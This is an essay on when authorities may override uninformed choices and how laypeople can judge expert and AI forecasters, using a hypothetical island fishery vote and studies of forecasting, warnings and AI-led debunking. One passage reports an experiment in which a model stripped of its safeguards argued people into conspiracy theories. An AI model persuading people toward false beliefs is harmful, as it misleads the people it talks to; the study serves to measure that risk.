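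This resembles Feinberg's rule that a choice must be more voluntary when more is at stake, but Buchanan and Brock openly accept the awkward consequence that the same patient, with the same understanding, may be competent to consent to an operation but not to refuse it. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) that competence depends on what a person is able to do, not on which answer she gives. In their view, if a refusal is so irrational that doctors should override it, the doctors should say so rather than pretend that the patient is incompetent.

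Ian Wilks defended the scale in 1997 with the example of a tightrope walker who might be good enough to perform with a net but not without one. A fall without the net is more dangerous, so the performance demands more skill. The example is partly persuasive, but the net doesn't change how well she walks, only how sure we want to be of her skill before letting her start. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress argue similarly in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* that the ability a decision requires stays the same, but the evidence that someone has it should be stronger when the danger is greater.

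Their version fits the island better, but it still depends on the forecast. By the AI's figures, voting to stay open is the more dangerous choice, with an expected loss of 60 against 30. By the disbelieving islanders' figures, it is slightly safer, with 27 against 30. Whoever decides which voters face the stricter test has therefore already taken a side on the forecast. This is tolerable if the scale determines only how carefully to inquire, since we can look closely at a choice that may be disastrous without assuming that it is, but much less tolerable if the scale determines the answer.

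Suppose that stopping an islander from making a mistake that information would have cured spares her 30 units of harm, and that interfering with anyone else only burdens them. Interference is then worthwhile when the chance of such a mistake exceeds the burden divided by the burden plus 30. If overruling a vote imposes a burden of 40, the chance must be above 57%. But if preventing the mistake spared her 1,000 units, because a collapse would be so terrible, the chance would need to be only about 4%. The government would almost certainly reach that figure, even for islanders who passed most of the tests. When the stakes are very high, the inquiry hardly matters and the size of the harm decides whether to interfere, as hard paternalists say it should.

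### What a finding of ignorance permits

The same calculation gives lower thresholds for milder kinds of interference. Another letter might impose a burden of 1 on someone who already understands the forecast, so it is worth sending if the chance of a correctable mistake is above 3%. A delay might impose a burden of 3 on her, so it is worth imposing if that chance is above 9%.

The chance that a rejecter is making a curable mistake is lower than the chance that she is ignorant, because some ignorant people would vote the same way if they were informed. If 60% of informed islanders reject the forecast, then probably about 60% of the ignorant would still reject it once they understood it. In that case 36% of rejecters are ignorant, and information would change the votes of 40% of those, or about 15% of all rejecters. That justifies a letter and a delay, but falls far short of justifying closure.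 If only 10% of informed islanders reject the forecast, 77% of rejecters are ignorant, and information would change the votes of 90% of those, or about 70% of all rejecters. On these invented numbers, that would justify even overruling the vote.

A government can't justify overruling a vote if a letter would be enough to inform voters. The Mental Capacity Act requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating that person as unable to decide, and the same reasoning applies to voters.

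Postponing the vote would not protect the fish, because the boats would keep fishing in the meantime. The government would have to close the fishery for a season, and the islanders would bear part of the loss that they voted to avoid. So a delay needs a fixed end and a stated purpose, such as a round of briefings followed by a second vote. If the islanders then understand the forecast and reject it again, they have rebutted the presumption, and a further delay would in effect override their decision.

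Even in court, a finding of incapacity doesn't let the expert make the decision. After Roberts ruled against Sudiksha, a separate hearing had to decide which treatment was in her best interests. Judges at that stage must consider what the patient wants and believes. Rees weighed BV's religious convictions and his fear of surgery before authorising the operation. Theis said her finding about GWS applied only for the time being and needed close review.

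Overruling a choice on grounds of ignorance makes most sense when nobody can inform the person before the harm arrives, as with the officer at the bridge. If a fishery may collapse in some years' time, the government has time to send many more letters. If it did run out of time, it would have to ask what the ignorant voters would have chosen had they understood the forecast, and its best evidence would be the sample of islanders it had briefed. If most of them wanted to keep fishing, closing the fishery because their neighbours hadn't understood the letter would impose a result that those neighbours would probably have voted against even if they had understood it.

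## When it is reasonable to doubt a forecaster

A fisherman who doubts the AI can't redo its calculations, and neither can a tribunal deciding whether his doubt is reasonable. They can still ask whether the AI is trustworthy, just as a patient can choose a good doctor without studying medicine.

### Judging an expert from outside

Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on how novices can choose between rival experts, gives the example of someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, which gives him a very good reason to doubt everything he heard, even though he hasn't checked any of it against the traffic.

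Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before.

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because only specialists can tell whether most of the premises are true. But a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he fails to rebut any of hers, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, which a practised debater or a well-coached witness can also give. An AI model can answer almost any objection this way, so quick, smooth answers are very little evidence of its expertise.

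Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds of the claim by 80/20 = 4, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds rise fourfold again and the novice's confidence reaches 94%. But a follower who believes whatever the first expert believes would have agreed with her either way, so he leaves the novice at 80%, as would a thousand more followers like him. Goldman shows that even a follower who agrees with the expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if he is equally likely to agree when she is right and when she is wrong.

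Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Still, knowing who paid for a study helps a novice judge it.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. An expert who keeps getting such things right must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

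Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, applies the same approach to citizens who have to vote on technical matters. They should ask whether an expert is in a position to know, whether she is honest, and whether she answers her critics. To illustrate the third question, Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils, and even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

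Anderson tried her criteria on global warming and found that a person with a high-school education could apply them with a simple web search. Wikipedia led to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of the papers accepted human-caused warming and none rejected it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether such methods reliably give novices better-justified opinions when experts disagree. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. That is sensible advice for a reader of science news, but it doesn't help the islanders on polling day, because voting either way relies on some estimate of the risk.

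Many of these criteria don't fit an AI, which has no degree and no standing among its peers. The islanders would have to judge it by its record, its owner's interests, and how the owner responds when someone points out a mistake.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Even if the islanders decide that the AI knows more about fisheries than they do, they must still decide what to do with their own estimate of 10%.

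The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2012) argues in *Epistemic Authority* that the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it. I defer because I judge, as conscientiously as I can, that the authority's belief is more likely to survive my own reflection than one I work out myself. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

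A simple calculation supports deferring to experts. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson answers 60% correctly. If the layperson always adopts the expert's answer, he is right 90% of the time. If he sometimes prefers his own, he does worse, unless he can tell which questions the expert gets wrong.

But the layperson's opinion is still worth something. If their errors are independent, the expert is right and the layperson wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions, and the layperson is right and the expert wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when they disagree, the expert is right 36 times out of 42, or 86% of the time. When they agree, she is right 93% of the time. The layperson should take her answer in both cases, but he should be less sure of it when he had thought otherwise. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, but it can matter a great deal for a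 forecast, because a modest discount could take the islanders' estimate below their 30% threshold for closing.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should neither always replace our own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she prefers to treat experts as advisers. One of her worries is that if an authority's word has replaced all my own reasons, I have no basis for recognizing that he is wrong when he says something outrageous.

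Replacing one's own judgment with an expert's seems most reasonable when the expert has already considered what the layperson knows. A good fisheries scientist will have heard that catches vary from year to year, so an islander who points this out adds nothing. But the scientist may not have heard that the fish now spawn on the other side of the island.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority in this sense. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that it can, even if it has no beliefs and no intention to tell anyone anything. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate predictions are enough, because expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. On that view, we should trust a person who uses the system competently, rather than the system itself. The islanders don't need to settle this. A sailor would be foolish to ignore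 a barometer with a good record, even though it understands nothing. But the barometer doesn't give him a duty to believe it, and he can't ask whether it has allowed for the new spawning ground. To find out, he needs either a person who can check or an AI that responds to the question with more than fluent words.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and sheep ate it with the grass. On 20 June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, so that the sheep would take in no more and soon lose what they had. In late July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

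The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in Cumbria and described their experience in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soils, where plants can keep absorbing caesium for years.

The farmers didn't know this chemistry either, and there is little sign that they foresaw a ban lasting 26 years. They lost faith in the scientists for other reasons. Officials told them to keep their sheep on the valley grass, though they needed that grass for later in the year. Scientists fenced some sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would help. Farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination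 came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists assured them that it came from Chernobyl, but later conceded that only about half of it did.

Most of this distrust was reasonable by Goldman's and Anderson's criteria. The scientists had studied caesium in a different kind of soil, ignored people who knew the animals, and overstated their certainty. A tribunal could have found out much of this in the first summer, before anyone knew how the forecast would turn out and without deciding who was right about caesium.

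People tell this story because the experts were wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often local doubts are justified. The Cumbrian farmers who doubted a reassuring forecast had reason to expect something worse, whereas the islanders who doubt the AI conclude that they are safer than it forecasts. But if its 60% is unreliable, the real chance might as easily be 90%, so the islanders need evidence for their 10% beyond reasons to distrust the AI.

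### After a false alarm

Forecasters also lose trust when they warn of a disaster that doesn't happen. For *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers in a laboratory to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and found that they reacted with less fear when he threatened them again.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied people on the Carolina coast who were ordered to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 and then faced Hurricane Fran less than two months later. The false alarm over Bertha had little effect on whether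 they left for Fran. One possible explanation is that people can see on television that a hurricane was real but went elsewhere, while they have no such evidence when a tornado never forms.

How much trust a forecaster should lose after a false alarm depends on the probability she gave. Suppose the islanders think the AI is equally likely to be calibrated or to exaggerate, and that if it exaggerates, collapses follow only 20% of its 60% forecasts. If a fishery with a 60% forecast survives, that outcome had a 40% chance if the AI is calibrated and an 80% chance if it exaggerates. The islanders' confidence that it is calibrated should fall from 50% to 33%. If five such fisheries in a row survive, it should fall to about 3%. A single false alarm therefore justifies some doubt, but it is a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

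Warnings can also be worth heeding even if most turn out to be false. If the islanders always closed the fishery at a 35% chance of collapse, just above their threshold, about 65 of every 100 closures would be unnecessary, but they would still lose less on average than if they kept it open. People who expect a good forecaster to be right most of the time will stop trusting this one too soon. Stating the probability seems to help. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but volunteers followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty.

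### What the AI systems' record shows

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, has two kinds of question. A computer program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and are more often about single events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, based its July finding of parity on systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. So the Institute found no evidence of a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

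Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Answering 50% to every question would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. So even the best forecasters, human or AI, are far from perfect foresight, partly because some events are very hard for anyone to foresee.

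Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally update their forecasts and work in teams, which do better than individuals. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that the Institute itself says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another objection, from a survey of forecasters, that developers enter several AI systems every two weeks and, with enough attempts, one will eventually reach parity by luck.

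The near-tie on Metaculus this summer makes it more believable that professionals and bots forecast about equally well, because both groups answered the same questions in the same season. Wilson reports, however, that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but in mid-October Harford said only that more human forecasts were coming.

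Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that forecasters can copy the market's price, which they see on market questions and which is already a good forecast. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The Institute's own basic models scored 68.1 on these questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Dominus adds that a forecast can resemble a price without being a copy, and that the superforecasters saw the prices too.

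An AI that repeats the market price is like Goldman's follower, who adds nothing to what his leader already believes. Nobody runs a market on the islanders' fishery, so an AI whose record came from reading prices well might have little to offer them. Results on the dataset questions are more encouraging, because those questions have no market price to copy and 17 AI entries already ranked above the superforecasters on them in July. Forecasting a fishery with decades of catch records seems more like answering those questions.

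Even so, a forecaster with a good average record can be weak on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The islanders should therefore ask how accurate the AI's forecasts about fisheries have been.

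### A treaty at 1%

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had to decide in July 2026 whether to believe a forecast he disliked. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's forecaster gave it 1%, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His movement was putting much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

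Alexander didn't accept the numbers. He reasoned that AI forecasters had proved themselves on questions such as who will win the next election, and that the treaty was not that kind of question. He also pointed out that AI experts had outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI. But he was uneasy about rejecting the numbers, because he had been complaining that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters. He admitted that "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview".

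Evidence that doesn't depend on the treaty supports part of his case. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematics problems) during the year, and it has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so that miss alone proves little, but a long run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias.

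But that bias is about technology, and a treaty depends on what two governments decide. Questions of that kind are much closer to what these systems are good at. Experts also don't generally do better than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

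One way to test a doubt like Alexander's is to ask whether he would have raised it about a forecast he welcomed. If the AI forecasters had given the treaty a 40% chance, would he have told his readers to ignore it because the question was outside the tested range? If not, the range isn't his real reason. A tribunal could test the islanders' doubts the same way without assuming that the forecast was right. An islander who dismisses the AI's 60% forecast because it is about events too far in the future should also dismiss a 5% forecast from the same system.

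Alexander could also have accepted the 1% and supported the treaty anyway. A 1% chance of preventing an enormous harm may be worth a lot of money. He was uneasy because he treated disputing the odds as the only way to justify carrying on.

### Doubts that a good record leaves open

A forecaster's record covers only forecasts whose dates have passed. An AI that came out this year has no record of forecasts made five years ahead, and testing it on old events is risky because its training data may already include the outcomes. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that fail over longer periods. For example, expecting slow change works well when forecasting next month but may be a bad habit when forecasting 2040. Anyone can doubt a forecast on these grounds by comparing its date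 with the dates on the record. The doubt is weaker if the forecaster has done well two years ahead and the islanders are asking about three years ahead.

Some events, such as the treaty, have no close precedent. But people tend to think their own case is special. The island's fishery resembles hundreds of others, so an islander who says the AI's record doesn't apply to these waters should be able to name a difference that might matter. The Cumbrian farmers could have named one, because they knew their peaty hills were unlike lowland pasture, even though they couldn't have said how caesium behaved there.

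Forecasts about the effects of a choice raise further doubts. Alexander reports that about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not answer a voter's question. Governments mostly close fisheries that are already failing, so closed fisheries may collapse more often than open ones. A forecaster who learned only this pattern would conclude that closing a fishery makes collapse more likely. The islanders need to know what closing theirs would *cause*, given the current state of the stock.

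Researchers at the Institute are testing whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a decision. They use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay it many times. Until AI systems do well in such tests, their record on ordinary questions gives only partial support to a forecast about what a policy will do. Voters can understand this even if they can't check any of the AI's reasoning, because most of its record is on questions such as who will win an election, and they are asking what will happen if they close the fishery.

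Outsiders can also see the interests of the AI's owner. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts from systems controlled by some of the world's most powerful companies, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future. A company that sells farmed fish might own the AI that recommends closing the fishery. A thousand honest forecasts about elections and share prices would not rule out a slanted one about fish, since the owner had no reason to slant the others. The islanders could ask a rival company for a second forecast. But many AI forecasters are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software for research, so the two companies may have built on the same model. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that the agreement of Goldman's follower is.

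If the islanders' suspicion of the owner counts equally against every forecast from every company, it can't explain why they rejected this one. It is a much better reason to doubt the forecast if they can point to something the owner would gain from a closure.

The difficulty with AI forecasts may now be that they explain too much, rather than too little. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to forecast that Americans had a 7% chance of halving their rate of colds by 2040, and cited 212 sources. Hardly any voter would read them, and the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its number. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* says public forecasts should come with reasoning that can persuade even people whose identity is tied up in the opposite view. Islanders can't judge a model of fish stocks, but they can check the parts of an explanation that they know about. If the AI reports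 that the fleet landed 900 tonnes last year and the harbour's books show 1,400, they have a reason to doubt the forecast without knowing any fisheries science.

Harford describes a different loss. People who work out a forecast together learn from doing it, and experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised. Islanders who receive a forecast from an AI miss these benefits, however good the forecast is. That gives them a reason to make their own forecasts as well, but not to think the AI's is wrong.

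A forecast can also contain choices about values, and laypeople need not defer to anyone on those. The philosopher Heather Douglas made the general argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while not counting them could harm people's health, so Douglas argues that scientists who have to decide should consider which mistake would be worse. *The Rightful Place of Science*, which contains her lectures on science and democracy, opens by tying scientists' authority to their values and behaviour as well as their results. Anderson also thinks that scientists have no special expertise in such value judgements and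 that ordinary citizens may criticise them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists could avoid these choices by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. But even when an AI reports only a 60% chance of collapse, someone has to decide what counts as a collapse. Suppose it means a fall of at least half in the catch, while the islanders had in mind a fall of nine-tenths when they put the loss at 100. If the AI gives only a 25% chance of a fall that large, there is a 35% chance of something in between. If the villages would lose only 10 in that case, the expected loss from staying open would be 25 + 3.5 = 28.5, just below the loss of 30 from closing. These islanders can accept all the AI's probabilities and still have a good objection to the headline figure of 60%.

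## What is known about why people reject warnings

The islanders may have good reasons to doubt the AI but have voted for other reasons. A tribunal that wants to know why they rejected the forecast needs surveys and experiments, because it can learn very little from the ballot.

### What a vote leaves open

Economists have the same problem when they try to infer how people make decisions from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers therefore tend to assume what people expect, and their conclusions about preferences depend on that assumption.

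An islander who compares expected losses votes to stay open when *p* × *L* is less than *C*, where *p* is the chance of collapse, *L* is the loss from collapse and *C* is the loss from closing. Observers can infer from his vote that the inequality holds for him, but they can't infer any of the three numbers. If they assume that he accepts the AI's 60%, they will conclude that he puts a high value on the fishing life. If they instead assume that he accepts the ministry's losses of 100 and 30, they will conclude that he puts the chance of collapse below 30%.

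Watching more of the islander's choices doesn't separate *p*, the chance of loss he expects, from *L*, the size of that loss. Suppose the ministry offers compensation for closing and raises it until he would switch his vote, at which point closing would cost him a net 27. The ministry now knows that his *p* × *L* is 27, but that could mean a 27% chance of losing 100, a 60% chance of losing 45 or a 90% chance of losing 30.

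Manski's solution is to ask people for their probabilities. For a rejected forecast, a survey needs to ask whether people heard it, what it said, how likely they think the event is, and whether they would make the same choice if the event were certain. The last question is meant to identify people who think something else matters more, but it doesn't work on the island.

| Reason for the vote | Heard the forecast? | What did it say? | Own estimate | Same vote if collapse were certain? | Same vote if the chance were 60%? |
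| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-receipt | No | Doesn't know | 10% | No | No |
| Misunderstanding | Yes | 60% chance of a bad season | 60% | No | Yes |
| Disbelief | Yes | 60% chance of losing the stock | about 27% | No | No |
| Outweighing | Yes | 60% chance of losing the stock | 60% | No | Yes |

If collapse were certain, almost everyone would vote to close the fishery. Even villagers who put the loss from closing at 70 would prefer that to a certain loss of 100. Only those who put it above 100 would still vote to keep fishing, so a ministry that asked only how people would vote if collapse were certain would find hardly anyone for whom the fishing life outweighed the forecast. It should instead ask how they would vote if the AI's own estimate of the risk were right. People who took the forecast to mean a bad season would also vote to keep fishing, so the ministry must first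 ask them what the forecast said.

People's stated estimates of a danger may be unreliable. A man who loves fishing, for example, may lower his estimate to make his vote look sensible, without noticing. Asking for his estimate before the campaign starts and again afterwards would make this easier to detect.

### An unfamiliar word

Typhoon Haiyan reached the Philippines on 8 November 2013 and killed more than 6,000 people, many of them in a storm surge, which is seawater that a storm drives onto land. The weather agency, PAGASA, had issued warnings, but many local residents had never heard of a storm surge, according to *Storm surge awareness in the Philippines prior to Typhoon Haiyan* (2016).

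The German development agency GIZ interviewed people afterwards and concluded that there had been enough time to evacuate. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's description of the findings, one interviewee hadn't understood "storm surge" but said that people would have left if the authorities had said "tsunami" or "tidal wave". Many residents and political decision-makers admitted that they didn't know the term. These people had received the warning but could not have restated it, so they were ignorant under any of the views about paternalism. A more familiar word might have been enough to inform them.

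This explanation may be too simple. People interviewed after a disaster are guessing when they say what would have made them leave. Earlier studies also found that residents who knew of PAGASA's warning had underestimated how severe the typhoon would be, and someone who knows what a storm surge is can still expect a small one. Jibiki, Kure and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of early warning systems*, tested the usual account quantitatively and could not conclude that the misunderstood term was to blame.

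### Doubting the assumptions

If people disagree with experts only because they don't know what the experts think, telling them should close most of the gap. Sapienza and Zingales (2013) tried this in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, which compared the answers of 41 economists at leading universities with those of samples of about 1,000 American households on 19 policy questions. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average, and still by 30 points when the economists were matched with members of the public who had similar politics and a similar trust in markets. The two groups differed most on the questions where the economists agreed most among themselves.

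For three of the questions, the interviewers told a new sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer. Support for a carbon tax over fuel standards for cars rose from 23% to 26%, and the share who thought NAFTA had benefited Americans rose from 46% to 51%. But the share who thought stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

Seventy percent of the public expected fuel standards to make cars more expensive, so people had not simply overlooked the costs. Sapienza and Zingales then asked those who preferred the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to return the money from a fuel tax by cutting other taxes. Only 17% would. Of those who would not, 51% said they didn't trust the government to do it, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. Economists tend to assume that the government will return the money, while these people were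 judging a tax whose revenue it might not return.

People were told what experts think in one sentence, with no argument to consider, so a full explanation might have worked better. They may also have come up with the reasons they gave interviewers after making up their minds. Still, the study points to a kind of rejection that the four island groups don't cover.

Suppose the ministry's figure of 30 for the loss from closing includes compensation it has promised, and the loss would be 65 without it. Islanders who accept the 60% forecast but don't expect to receive the compensation will compare an expected loss of 60 from staying open with a loss of 65 from closing, and vote to stay open. They would answer all the questions in the table the same way as people who put the fishing life first, although they may value it no more than the ministry does. To find them, a survey has to ask what people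 expect to happen if the fishery closes.

### Overconfidence

Some people reject expert opinion because they know little and think they know a lot. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies covering seven subjects on which scientists largely agree, as well as Covid vaccines and precautions. The studies measured how strongly people opposed the consensus, how much they thought they knew, and how much they actually knew. The strongest opponents knew the least and rated their knowledge highest.

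*Confidently Wrong* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, asks whether inferring ignorance from disagreement is circular, since rejecting a consensus doesn't by itself prove that someone is ignorant. It would be circular if the test of knowledge included the disputed claims. But Light and colleagues tested people on basic science, which both sides accept, so their evidence of ignorance is independent of the disputed claims.

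Overconfidence could also explain why teaching people the science has worked less well than scientists hoped. In Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light suggests that people who think they already know a subject have little reason to learn about it.

*Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about the safety of genetically modified food and about human-caused global warming, but those who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found high confidence among both strong supporters and strong opponents of science. So a confident islander is not necessarily ignorant, and an islander who trusts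 the AI may also be overconfident.

These results are also averages. Suppose 45% of the people who reject a forecast and 30% of those who accept it fail a test of basic knowledge. Rejecters do worse as a group, but 55% of them pass, so anyone who assumes a particular rejecter is ignorant will be wrong more often than right.

### What facts can change

The best evidence that some people reject expert accounts because they lack facts comes from experiments in which they argue with an AI. In the first such study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, in about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the AI about something else. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100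 before and after. In two experiments, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control groups. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded two months later.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that their public data file contained stray rows. The main finding still looks sound. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but still shows belief falling by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

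In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the AI's answers, presenting the exchange as a debate and announcing that the AI would try to change people's minds made no clear difference. The study could detect only fairly large differences, so some of these changes may have small effects.

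The method also works on beliefs bound up with politics and identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used it to reduce confidence in claims of election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. An experiment described by the ADL, an anti-hate organisation, did the same for antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method also works on rumours about recent events, such as the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, when there is not yet much evidence to correct them with. This is closer to the position of forecasters, who are warning about something that hasn't happened yet.

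Someone who changes their mind after a conversation with an AI was not necessarily ignorant before it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. About nine in ten of the theories were false. People who change their minds may therefore have learned something or been misled, and the size of the change doesn't show which.

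In another experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. Arguing against the theories then lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6 points. The ministry could use the same design by having an AI argue to some islanders that the chance of collapse is 60% and to others that it is 10%, with both versions using only facts that the islanders can check. Running only the first version would mainly show that the AI is persuasive. If the first version moved people much further than the second, they had probably lacked facts that support the forecast.

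Most believers also kept their beliefs. In the two experiments of *Just the Facts*, only 16.5% and 23.1% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation. The rest had heard a case made specifically for them, so they didn't still believe just because they hadn't heard the other side.

### A forecast from a machine

Some islanders might discount the 60% because an AI produced it. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, so a false alarm might harm an AI's reputation more than a scientist's. But Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

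In the newer debunking experiments, the source matters less than the argument. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with low trust, it still fell by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* used an experiment with 955 people to test whether the messenger had to be an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the effect didn't depend on whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person.

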